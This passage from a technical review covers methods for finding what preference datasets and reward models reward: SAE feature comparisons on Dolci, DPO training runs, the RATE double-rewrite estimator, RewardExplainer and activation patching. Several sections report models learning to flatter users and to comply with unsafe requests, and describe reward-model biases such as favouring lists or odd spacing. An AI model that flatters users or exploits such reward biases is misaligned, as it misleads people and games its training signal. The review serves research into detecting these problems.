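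They used these clusters to examine Dolci, the preference dataset for Olmo 3. Its roughly 260,000 pairs include some that compare a large model's response with a small model's.

### Grouping pairs without the labels

A refusal may be the better response to some requests and the worse response to others, which an average over the whole dataset can hide. The researchers therefore grouped pairs with similar content before looking at which response was chosen.

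The grouping must not use the chosen-minus-rejected differences. If it did, each group would consist of pairs selected for having similar differences, and finding a difference inside the group would prove nothing. So the researchers grouped pairs by the sum of the two sides. Let $c_{ig}$ be the fraction of tokens in the chosen response of pair $i$ on which feature $g$ fires, and $r_{ig}$ the same for the rejected response. The pair's total activity for a feature cluster $R$ is

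$$s_{i} = \sum_{g \in R} (c_{ig} + r_{ig})$$

and its signed difference is

$$u_{i} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{g \in R} \big( \mathbf{1}[c_{ig} > 0.01] - \mathbf{1}[r_{ig} > 0.01] \big)$$

where $|R|$ is the number of features in the cluster and each bracket counts as 1 if the feature fires on more than 1% of the tokens. For a cluster of four features, the calculation might look like this:

| Feature | Chosen | Rejected | Counts as |
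|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 0% | +1 |
| B | 3% | 2% | 0 |
| C | 0.5% | 0% | 0 |
| D | 2% | 0.2% | +1 |

The signed difference is 2/4, or 0.5, and the total activity is 0.117. Swapping the labels would change the signed difference to −0.5 but leave the total unchanged, so the labels can't affect which group the pair joins.

After setting aside the 5% of pairs with the least activity, the researchers sorted the rest into 512 groups, with a median of 401 pairs each. In a second analysis, they grouped pairs by the features active in the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so this grouping doesn't depend on the labels either.

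### Comparing each group with the rest of the data

For each group and feature cluster, the researchers average the signed difference within the group and subtract the average over all other pairs. They do this because chosen responses may be longer throughout the dataset, which could make many features look preferred everywhere.

Suppose that extra length adds 0.10 to the signed difference of every feature cluster. In a group of pairs about cooking, the (invented) averages might be:

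| Feature cluster | Inside the group | Rest of the data | Inside minus rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking terms | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Praise for the user | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.20 |
| Safety warnings | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

If the differences between chosen and rejected responses are compared with zero, cooking terms look preferred and safety warnings look neutral. Subtracting the difference expected from length shows that cooking terms looked preferred only because the chosen responses are longer, and that the chosen responses in this group contain fewer warnings than their length would suggest.

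Real length effects are less uniform, partly because of the 1% threshold. A feature that fires at random on 2% of tokens passes the threshold in about 64% of 50-token responses and 90% of 400-token responses. For a feature that fires on 0.5% of tokens, the figures are about 22% and 5%, because a single firing is enough to pass in a short response. In longer responses, common features can therefore pass more often and rare ones less often. The subtraction still works if the effect of length on a given cluster is the same inside and outside the group.

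Subtracting the difference found in other groups doesn't fully remove the effect of length if the length gap varies between groups. If length added 0.25 in the cooking group and 0.10 elsewhere, all three feature clusters would still be 0.15 too high. An online viewer for the Dolci results, published by the interpretability company Goodfire, partly corrects for this. Its default ranking also subtracts how polarised a group is on features in general, and how polarised a feature cluster is across groups.

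Both subtractions remove real preferences along with length. If the chosen responses used more bold text by the same amount in every group, bold text would score zero in every group, even though the difference would be present throughout DPO training. The rankings are therefore good for finding odd local preferences but poor for finding a bias that runs through the whole dataset.

### The split-half check

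The 814 feature clusters and 512 groups form about 417,000 combinations, some of which will show large differences by chance. The researchers split the dataset into even and odd rows, recalculated each difference in both halves, and kept only the combinations whose difference had the same sign in both.

Requiring the same sign in both halves is a weak filter by itself, because a difference made of pure noise passes half of the time. The ranking is a stronger filter. It uses the smaller of the two halves' effects, so a combination ranks high only if its effect is large in both. But the two halves contain the same topics, templates and source models, so a confound such as length or the author's writing style would still replicate.

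Goodfire advises using the significance scores for ranking, not as literal probabilities, because the pairs are not independent and the scores are inflated.

### Predictions tested by training

A feature can differ between chosen and rejected responses without the model learning from the difference. To see which differences it does learn from, the researchers trained the fine-tuned Llama model on Dolci with DPO. They had the model answer Dolci prompts before and after training and measured how much each feature cluster's activity changed.

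The predicted differences explained 90% of the variation in these changes ($R^2 = 0.9$) for the groups based on response content and 58% for the groups based on prompts. The researchers expected the weaker result for prompt groups because each one often makes up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs.

DPO did not guarantee the high figure, because it only has to widen the preference margin, and the trained model writes its own answers instead of copying either response. The training run therefore provides evidence, which comparisons within the dataset cannot, that the listed differences predict what a model trained on these pairs will do.

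The high $R^2$ doesn't show that any single feature's difference in the data caused that feature to change in the model. The intervention was the whole dataset, and hundreds of feature clusters changed together. Suppose DPO taught the model only to sound more like the large model that wrote many of the chosen responses. Every feature typical of the large model would then increase roughly in proportion to its difference in the data, and the $R^2$ would be just as high. Testing one feature requires changing what the dataset teaches about it and training again. The researchers did this for several behaviours, with mixed success.

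### Formatting that changes together

DPO on Dolci made the model use more bold text, emoji, horizontal rules, tables and em dashes. The researchers tried to stop the model from learning these styles, targeting one at a time, for example by leaving tokens that showed that style out of the training or by adding a term to the loss that accounts for it. They then counted all five styles in the model's answers by searching for the characters, so the counts don't rely on a judge's opinion.

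Every kind of method also reduced the styles it wasn't aimed at. Linear probes for a single style, such as bold text, acted more like detectors of formatting in general. SAE features were more selective but removed less of the target style, probably because each one covers only some of the contexts where the style appears.

A program can tell apart at least five formatting differences in the dataset, but training doesn't easily separate them because a chosen response with more bold text than the rejected one is likely to have other decoration too.

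### Flattery about physics

The prompt-based analysis found a group of physics questions whose chosen responses flatter the user. In one example, the user complains that nobody explains what a photon is, and the chosen response begins by calling the user "absolutely right to be frustrated".

The researchers wrote 100 physics prompts containing nonsense equations and had GPT-5.5 rate how much each answer praised the question, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating rose from 1.32 before DPO to 2.18 after it. Adding a flattery term to the loss lowered the average to 1.80 at the strongest setting, still well above its level before DPO.

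On a wider set of 15 sycophancy tests, the model scored high before DPO, and its scores changed only slightly afterward. Training on Dolci seems to have taught the model a narrow habit of praising physics questions, and the researchers found little clear flattery in the rest of the data.

### Removing the suspect pairs

The safety results are the best evidence that particular pairs in the dataset matter. The content-based analysis had found groups in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request. The researchers scored every response for refusal, using a mean-difference direction between harmful and harmless prompts, then dropped the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response refused most strongly relative to the chosen one. The table gives the average rate of harmful responses on several safety benchmarks:

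| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | After DPO without those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% |

(The Tulu model used a different preference dataset.) Losing a random 5% of the data would be very unlikely to have this effect. But training on the full dataset also made all four models more willing to answer harmless requests, so the pairs reduced refusals in general. The two responses in each dropped pair differ in more than refusal, because complying responses are usually longer and more detailed than refusals.

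In two other cases, removing the suspect pairs before training did not prevent the change in the model's behavior. The prompt-based analysis had found a group of requests for crude fan fiction. The model's score on the researchers' scale for this kind of content rose from 3.26 before DPO to 3.87 after it, and to 3.91 when they removed the whole group. The model also became better at naming the benchmark that a description refers to, going from 8% to 25%, and to 28% when they removed the group that seemed responsible.

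To explain the fan fiction, the researchers point to a much larger set of similar examples in the earlier fine-tuning data. During DPO, other pairs that merely resemble fan fiction may have strengthened a habit the model already had. This explanation is plausible, but they haven't tested it by removing the earlier examples. Whether or not it is correct, the feature comparison correctly predicted that the behaviour would increase but did not identify the pairs that caused it.

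### Features learned from the differences themselves

The SAE for Dolci learned its features from ordinary text, and most of them have nothing to do with how two responses differ. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the differences themselves. They took a text embedding of each response (a vector that summarises its meaning), subtracted one from the other, and trained a separate SAE on the results for each dataset. Each SAE has only 32 features, and about four are active on each pair. A feature's value can be positive or negative, and the sign shows which response has more of the property.

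A language model then described each feature from five example pairs. A second model used each description to label up to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the description only if these labels correlated significantly with the feature.

Until this point, the method doesn't use the preference labels at all. Movva and colleagues call these differences "measurable preferences", meaning those that the dataset could reveal if people cared about them. To find out which ones people do care about, they fitted a logistic regression for each feature:

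$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

where $z$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in word count between responses A and B, and $\beta$ is the feature's effect with length held constant. This deals with length more directly than the Dolci comparison does, as long as one coefficient for word count is enough to describe its effect.

They applied this to seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture, and a set of Reddit comments. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code. These are some of the effects on how often a response wins:

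| Dataset | Property of the response | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19% | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14% | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% | 13% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7% | 10% |

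The same property can help a response in one dataset and hurt it in another. Responses with flippant jokes are chosen more often on Reddit and LMArena but rejected more often in HH-RLHF. Strong but opposite preferences could therefore cancel out in a mean-difference direction computed from a mixture of these datasets.

A feature's name can also mislead readers about why annotators made a choice. Community Alignment's annotators mostly describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the −34%. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. The annotators were apparently rejecting off-topic answers, but a reward model could learn to penalise any mention of the environment.

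Movva and colleagues say that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them. Each regression controls for length but not for the other 31 features, so the apparent preference for headings and bold text could partly reflect better organisation. In joint regressions on the ten strongest features from each of five datasets, most stayed significant (43 of 50 in one analysis and 47 in another), which makes it less likely that the features simply duplicate one another. Properties that the SAE missed could still explain the correlations.

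Using all 32 features together to predict the labels closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing and a trained reward model. The share was 93% on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, where most of the predictable preference depends on something these features don't describe.

### Relabelling 1,000 pairs

In many of the LMArena pairs where the anti-refusal feature was strong, one response correctly declined a toxic request, the other produced unsafe content, and users chose the unsafe one. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. The swap raised accuracy on the safety section of the RewardBench 2 benchmark from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Performance on everything else stayed within the margin of error.

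This is a large effect, and it shows that the pairs selected using the feature matter. But the swap doesn't test refusal alone because, like shuffling labels, it affects every difference in the pair. If the refusals were also shorter and more formal, the reward model also received 1,000 examples favouring short, formal answers. Swapping 1,000 other pairs with similar gaps in length and tone, but no refusal, would show how much those differences contributed.

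### Steering with a list of features

Lists of features can also serve for steering, as Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, showed with Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models. For about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, they measured how much more often each feature fires in the chosen response than in the rejected one. They then averaged these differences separately for each feature that can appear in the prompt:

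$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} g_i(x_k)\, \big( \rho_j(y_{c,k}) - \rho_j(y_{r,k}) \big)$$

Here $g_i(x_k)$ is 1 if prompt $x_k$ strongly activates feature $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\rho_j$ is the fraction of response tokens on which feature $j$ fires. For a new prompt, the method adds up the rows of $A$ for the prompt's most active features. It then reduces the activation of the 16 response features with the lowest totals, wherever they are already active.

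On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation scored by GPT-4o, this raised Gemma 2 9B from 4.39 to 5.02, about the same as DPO (5.05). Qwen3 8B rose from 4.12 to 4.86, less than with DPO (5.52). On AlpacaEval, Gemma 2 9B did slightly worse with steering than without. Editing one fixed set of features for every prompt lowered the MT-Bench scores of all three models, so it seems to matter which prompt the differences came from.

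Wedgwood and colleagues then examined the 50 features in Gemma 2 9B that the method turns down most and the 50 it could turn up most. A language model classified 34 of the first group and 28 of the second as managing the conversation, for instance through filler phrases, polite openings and requests for clarification, compared with 15 of 50 random features. It classified 5 of the first group and 7 of the second as being about a particular topic, compared with 18 of the random features. No person has systematically checked these classifications.

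Conversational style dominates the ranking partly because the researchers added up each response feature's differences over all prompt features, without subtracting a baseline as the Dolci study did. A phrase that is slightly more common in chosen responses across all prompts will rank above a fact that matters greatly for a few prompts. Still, a plain mean-difference direction from this dataset would probably also emphasize conversational style.

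### How much one pair varies

None of the three studies counts the differences in a typical pair. *What's In My Human Feedback?* uses four active features, but that number can't serve as an estimate because the researchers chose it to get clear, distinct features. For Dolci, a rough count could be made by checking how many of the 814 clusters have signed differences clearly above or below zero in each pair.

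Individual pairs suggest that chosen and rejected responses differ in several features at once. One Dolci prompt asks which dataset would suit a research project on image segmentation. The rejected response is the single word "coco". The chosen response gives the same answer, so the two are equally correct, but it adds bold text, a heading, a justification, and facts about the dataset's contents. A model trained on such pairs could learn to explain its answers, format them, lengthen them, or memorise facts about benchmarks, and the label is equally consistent with all of these.

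The photon pair is similar. Its rejected response gives a short definition and then calls itself accurate and concise, while the chosen one flatters the user, uses a lot of bold text and promises a physical explanation. A judge could easily have preferred the explanation and disliked the flattery, but DPO trains on both.

How the responses were produced affects which properties vary. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. For Community Alignment, researchers asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values, and those differ more in what they recommend. An experimenter who wants pairs that differ in content rather than manner would do better with the second approach. However, a feature list from either dataset only identifies the differences, and separating them requires responses rewritten to change one attribute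 at a time.

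## Rewritten responses that change one attribute

An experimenter can take one response, have a language model change a single attribute, and compare the reward model's scores for the two versions. This avoids having to find two natural responses that differ only in that attribute. If the longer version of an answer scores higher and everything else is the same, the reward model favours length. In practice, the language model usually changes other things as well.

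### What one rewrite also changes

The simplest way to estimate an attribute's effect on a reward model's scores, without rewriting any responses, is to take the average reward of responses with the attribute and subtract the average of those without it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) call this the naive estimate in *RATE*. If the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos than the positive ones, the naive estimate for positive sentiment includes the effect of typos.

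What they want to know is the average treatment effect,

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x, y(1)) - r(x, y(0)) \,\big]$$

where $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are versions of the same response with and without the attribute, identical in every other way. They had GPT-4o approximate the missing version, with instructions such as to make an answer longer and change nothing else. But GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos too, whatever it was supposed to change.

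Suppose a reward model subtracts 0.5 points for a long answer and 1.5 for typos. An experimenter starts with a short answer full of typos, has it lengthened, then has the result shortened again. The (invented) scores are:

| Version | Length | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Short | Yes | 2.0 |
| Rewrite | Long | No | 3.0 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Short | No | 3.5 |

The rewrite scores 1.0 higher than the original, so the model seems to reward length. The difference between the rewrite and its own rewrite is 3.0 − 3.5 = −0.5, which is correct because neither version has typos.

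### The double-rewrite estimator

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) makes this second comparison for every response in a dataset. Write $\mathrm{Re}(y, 1)$ for a rewrite that adds the attribute and $\mathrm{Re}(y, 0)$ for one that removes it. For a response that starts without the attribute, the estimated effect is

$$\delta = r\big(\mathrm{Re}(y, 1)\big) - r\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y, 1), 0)\big)$$

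and for one that starts with it,

$$\delta = r\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y, 0), 1)\big) - r\big(\mathrm{Re}(y, 0)\big)$$

The average of $\delta$ over the dataset estimates $\tau$.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects follow the same distribution whether it adds or removes the attribute, and in both the first and second rewrites. Individual side effects can vary, because random differences average out. The second assumption is that side effects and the attribute contribute separately to the reward. If typos lower the reward more in long answers than in short ones, RATE would measure the effect of length in text without typos, which may differ from its effect in the original text.

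A single rewrite of each response can be enough if half the responses start with the attribute and half start without it. The effect of tidying then cancels, as the effect of the answer letters does in CAA when they are balanced. The tidying effect doesn't cancel if one kind of response is messier than the other.

### Typos and vowels

To test this, Reber and colleagues used an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then scored all the reviews and rewrites with the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3. One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. Its rewrite, which no longer started with a vowel, scored −5.6, and so did the rewrite of the rewrite. The single-rewrite estimate for this review is therefore −2.0, and the RATE estimate is 0.

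As they added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while RATE stayed near zero. In a second test, they measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should also be about zero. As they made long reviews more likely to be positive, the naive estimate followed this correlation closely, the single-rewrite estimate fell slightly below zero, and RATE again hardly changed.

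These are good tests of the arithmetic, but they favour the method because a rewriter that fixes typos does so in both directions, and that side effect cancels.

### Length, complexity, helpfulness and sentiment

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to three reward models, FsfairX-LLaMA3, ArmoRM and OffsetBias. The responses came from IMDB film reviews, ELI5 (explanations written by Reddit users) and HelpSteer (answers with human ratings). The naive estimates were much larger than the RATE estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the "length bias" reported for reward models may mainly be an artefact of naive comparisons. Developers had trained OffsetBias to correct several biases in FsfairX-LLaMA3, including length. The RATE estimates suggest that the improvement on length is smaller than it first appears, and that OffsetBias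 may penalise complexity.

The paper gives the effect sizes only in a chart, but its appendix includes ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers rewritten for length. Between each original and its first rewrite, the longer version scores higher all eight times, with an average difference of 0.0188. Between the two rewrites, the longer version scores higher five times, with an average difference of 0.0020. The second average is about nine-tenths smaller, though eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate. For another ELI5 answer, about why shaking your limbs after stretching feels good, the effect of length changes from +0.013 in the first comparison to −0.011 in the second.

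Double rewriting is also cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### Comparing reward models with people

A reward model that favours an attribute may simply match human preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to make 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each pair. Four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists. The models' strong preference for lists therefore mostly matched people's preferences.

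Their sample pair for length shows a problem that a second rewrite can't fix. The short version says that exercise "strengthens muscles". The long one refers to "muscular fortification through resistance training", recommends at least 30 minutes a day, and says that people "may" benefit, so it adds jargon, detail and hedging as well as words. Shortening it again would probably remove much of what was added, so only the long side of the comparison would have these extra differences.

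All of their pairs also start from a response without the feature. If the second rewrite tidies the text further and this raises the score by $s$ points, the estimate becomes $\tau - s$. A dataset in which half of the starting responses have the feature and half don't would also cancel this error.

### Three rewriters instead of one

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model suggest attributes that a newer Skywork reward model might favour, then tested each one with rewritten pairs. They counted an attribute as a bias if the reward model preferred it and another language model, acting as a judge, did not. Of 17 final candidates, 10 passed significance tests for both models. The oddest was triple spaces between words, which raised the reward for answers about political opinions.

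Effects also depended on the type of prompt. Adding lists raised the reward by 2.30 for how-to questions but by only 0.02 for a broad mixture of prompts.

To reduce the influence of any one rewriter's habits, Wang and colleagues used three models from different companies. For individual responses, the reward changes from different rewriters had correlations of 0.51 to 0.53. They treat this as a sign of consistency, but some of the correlation comes from their method. They usually compared each rewrite with the original response instead of with a version rewritten back, so the same original score is subtracted for every rewriter. Even if the original and rewrite scores were unrelated and had equal spread, the differences would have a correlation of 0.5. The reward changes also include the effect of any tidying that all three rewriters did, although they were told not to fix mistakes.

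*DynaCF* (2026) uses similar edits to find preference pairs on which a reward model relies on superficial cues. It edits the chosen response to neutralise features such as formatting or tone, keeps the rejected response fixed, and records how much the difference in reward between the two changes and whether the preference flips. Because it uses the absolute size of the change, random increases and decreases both add to the measured sensitivity, whereas they would cancel in RATE's average.

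### RewardExplainer

The methods above test a chosen attribute over many responses. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a small language model to explain why a reward model scored one particular response above another. Its explanations are short descriptions of a behaviour, such as using bullet points or restating an equation before solving it. They test each description in four steps:

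1. A language model checks that the behaviour is present in the higher-scored response and absent or weaker in the lower-scored one, and marks the relevant phrases.
2. A rewriter adds the behaviour to the lower-scored response (ADD).
3. It removes the behaviour from the higher-scored response (REMOVE).
4. The reward model scores both edited responses. The description passes if ADD raised the reward and REMOVE lowered it.

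The explainer first learned to imitate descriptions written by GPT-4o. He et al. then trained it with DPO, using descriptions that passed both tests as chosen examples and others as rejected ones. They evaluated it on 300 new response pairs, with three descriptions per pair. The table compares GPT-4o with an explainer based on Qwen3-4B. "Fit" is how often a judge, shown only the description and the two responses, matched the description to the higher-scored response.

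| Reward model | Explainer | ADD | REMOVE | Both | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% | 75% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | RewardExplainer | 65% | 59% | 48% | 92% |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | GPT-4o | 50% | 44% | 35% | 79% |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | RewardExplainer | 59% | 52% | 41% | 86% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | GPT-4o | 49% | 47% | 38% | 77% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardExplainer | 56% | 53% | 43% | 87% |

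RewardExplainer's descriptions nearly always fit the higher-scored response, but fewer than half passed both tests. Many of them apparently describe a real difference between the responses that has little to do with the reward.

It is hard to tell how far these rates exceed chance. If edits moved the reward up or down at random, about half would pass ADD and a quarter would pass both. But judging by the percentages, He and colleagues appear to have divided by all 900 descriptions, which would count those that failed the first step as failures. They also made random edits, but they report only how well those edits preserved the response, not how often the edits moved the reward in the predicted direction.

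RewardExplainer rewrites only once, but testing in both directions gives some of the protection of a second rewrite. If the behaviour adds $\tau$ to the reward and tidying adds $c$, ADD changes the reward by $\tau + c$ and REMOVE by $-\tau + c$. A behaviour with no effect can't pass both tests, because $c$ would have to be positive for one and negative for the other. Half the difference between the two changes would estimate $\tau$, as long as $\tau$ and $c$ are each the same for both responses.

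Rewriting a response to change one attribute doesn't help when the edit also improves something else. In one example, the question is why cattle can fly, and the attribute is described as answering directly before giving context. The lower-scored response wrongly implies that cattle have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its reward from 0.30 to 3.03, but that sentence also gives a clear, correct answer.

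### Attributes that don't change alone

Some attributes can't change without affecting others. One answer that Reber and colleagues rewrote for sentiment lists what a criminal justice degree prepares someone to do. GPT-4o made it negative by writing that the degree is "unable to" do these things, and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Rewriting it back to positive raised the reward to 0.109. RATE attributes the whole 0.070 difference between the two rewrites to positive sentiment, even though the negative version is also false.

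Other changes remove information that a second rewrite can't restore. GPT-4o made a summary of a conversation about anxiety treatments less helpful by reducing it to "There are pills and talking". When asked to make this helpful again, it no longer had the original information, so it asked for more details. That reply scored slightly lower than the unhelpful version, and RATE therefore gives helpfulness a small negative effect for this response.

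An attribute may also not apply to a particular text. For example, GPT-4o turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one about making them "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues looked for such cases by hand and used only datasets where the attribute was consistently well defined.

A reward model may favour or penalise the rewriter's style, as Fein and colleagues found. Double rewriting puts both versions into that style, which keeps it out of the comparison. But the result then describes how the reward model scores the rewriter's prose, and may not apply to text by people or other models.

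Rewriting instructions can also introduce a confound. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) reproduces a prompt from earlier work by Jiang and colleagues in which the rewriter must improve the lower-scored response on one attribute and also make it better than the higher-scored response. If the preference flips, the cause may be something other than that attribute.

Imperfect rewrites can still be useful as training data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on approximate counterfactual text because perfect versions are out of reach. Measuring the effect of one attribute requires more exact counterfactuals.

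### From rewrites to patching

None of these reward differences shows where in the network an attribute takes effect. The closest existing work is by Fein and colleagues, who used rewrites to find directions in five reward models. For mathematics questions, they had a model expand correct answers from an average of 171 words to 477. They took the mean-difference direction between the long and short versions at the final token of the last layer, and removed it from the activations. This reduced the effect of length on how often the models preferred a correct answer to a wrong one. (Several newer models had penalised long answers, as the small probes in *reward-lens* suggested for an earlier Skywork model.)

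This shows that the direction affects the score, but it doesn't locate a component. If $p$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $w$ is the reward head, removing $p$ from the activation $h$ gives

$$w \cdot \big(h - (p \cdot h)\,p\big) = \big(w - (w \cdot p)\,p\big) \cdot h$$

The intervention happens after every attention head and MLP block has run, so if the reward head is linear, the intervention is the same as editing its weights.

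Patching could test those components by swapping activations between rewritten responses in a reward model, one component at a time. No published study appears to have done this, but suitable pairs exist. Fein and colleagues tested hedging with pairs such as "The answer is 42" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 42". Adding the hedge to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, a large effect that patching could trace.

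An experimenter could line up these two responses from the end, so that "answer", "is" and "42" each receive an activation computed for the same word. The swap would then carry over the hedge's effect on the activations at those words, without the mismatched words that made ordinary preference pairs hard to patch. The hedge's own words have no counterpart in the other response, so the experimenter would leave their activations unchanged. *reward-lens* lines up responses from the start, so it would need to be modified.

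Patching can still be possible when lengths differ. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) patches language models between prompts of different lengths, choosing the patch locations by their position in the response. Patching the question and certain filler words together recovered 16.2% of the difference in output for one model and 19.3% for another.

For longer rewrites, it is better to patch between the rewrite and the rewrite of that rewrite, since both have been through the rewriter. RATE cancels the rewriter's side effects only on average, so any single pair may still differ in tone or detail, and the experimenter would need to average the patching effects over many pairs. They could also patch between each original and its double rewrite, which should have the same attribute but differ in tidiness. A component with a large effect there may be responding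 to the rewriter's style.

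## Errors that remain when the pair is well matched

Even if a rewriter produces two responses that differ in only one attribute, patching between them could still mislead. A matched pair controls the text that the model reads, but a patch also creates an artificial internal state that the rest of the network has to process.

### States that no input produces

When an experimenter copies one activation into another run, each value comes from a real input, but the combination may not. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this is hard to avoid when patching single neurons. Suppose the activations of two neurons, over all inputs of one class, fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from the first input into the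 second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem, because every value of one neuron can occur with every value of the others.

They also tested three common methods of intervening on language models: adding a mean-difference vector, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping subspaces learned by distributed alignment search. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than sets of natural activations were from each other. They measured this with the earth mover's distance, which is how far, on average, the points in one set would have to move to turn it into the other.

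A patch can add an unnatural change $v$ to the activation $h$ without affecting the later computation. This happens if the next weight matrix $W$ gives $Wv = 0$, because then $W(h + v) = Wh$. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless. They call a divergence pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs, or if it changes behaviour only in some other context. The distinction depends on the claim being tested, because a change for which $Wv = 0$ can still mislead someone studying the individual weights in $W$.

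### A unit that fires only after patching

Grant and colleagues illustrate the pernicious case with a tiny network that has four inputs and three hidden units. Each hidden unit outputs zero unless its input is positive. The score is the sum of the hidden units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. The mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the last two rows of the table show the result of adding it to the class B states.

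| State | Activation | Hidden units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B1 + difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B2 + difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Both class B states now count as class A, so the steering seems to work. But B1 gets there through the third hidden unit, which never fires on a natural state. An experimenter who looked only at the score would credit the direction with a mechanism that the network doesn't use. (The paper says that the patch crosses the boundary only by way of this hidden pathway. That is true of B1, but B2 crosses it through a unit that A1 also uses.)

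The same patch can have a delayed effect. In an extended version of the network, a context value can push the output towards a third class, C. The patched B1 state switches to C once the context value passes 0.75, whereas a natural state needs at least 1.25. An experiment that used only low context values would not reveal this difference.

As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched B1 state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states. The hidden unit becomes inactive and the score drops to 0, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused the effect. But the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the exact average of A1 and A2. This average scores 0 even though A1 and A2 both score above 0, so the network doesn't classify it as class A. The projected state is no more natural than the patched one, so its score of 0 is little evidence about the original effect.

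### Distance checks and a training penalty

The simplest precaution is to measure how unusual each patched state is. The *reward-lens* library does this with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of activations on ordinary preference data. Unlike a plain distance, it takes account of which values normally occur together. If two neurons each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the state (1, 1) has a distance of about 1.0, while (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.5, although each neuron's value is ordinary by itself.

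The library then labels a distant state harmless if the patch had a small effect and pernicious if it had a large one. This rule is crude, because a large effect may be real and a small one may hide a change that would appear in another context. A short distance doesn't guarantee that a state is harmless either, since the network misclassifies the average of A1 and A2 even though it is exactly at the centre of class A.

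Grant and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by comparing the patched state with its nearest natural neighbours, isolating the part that those neighbours don't account for, and adding that part to many natural states. If the output never changes, the divergence is probably harmless, at least in the contexts tested.

They also try to prevent divergence when the experimenter is learning a direction. The usual training objective of distributed alignment search rewards only the predicted output and does nothing to keep the patched state realistic. Their correction adds a penalty for the distance between the patched state $\hat{h}$ and a target $h_{CL}$, which is the average of natural activations with the properties that the patched state is supposed to have:

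$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{CL})$$

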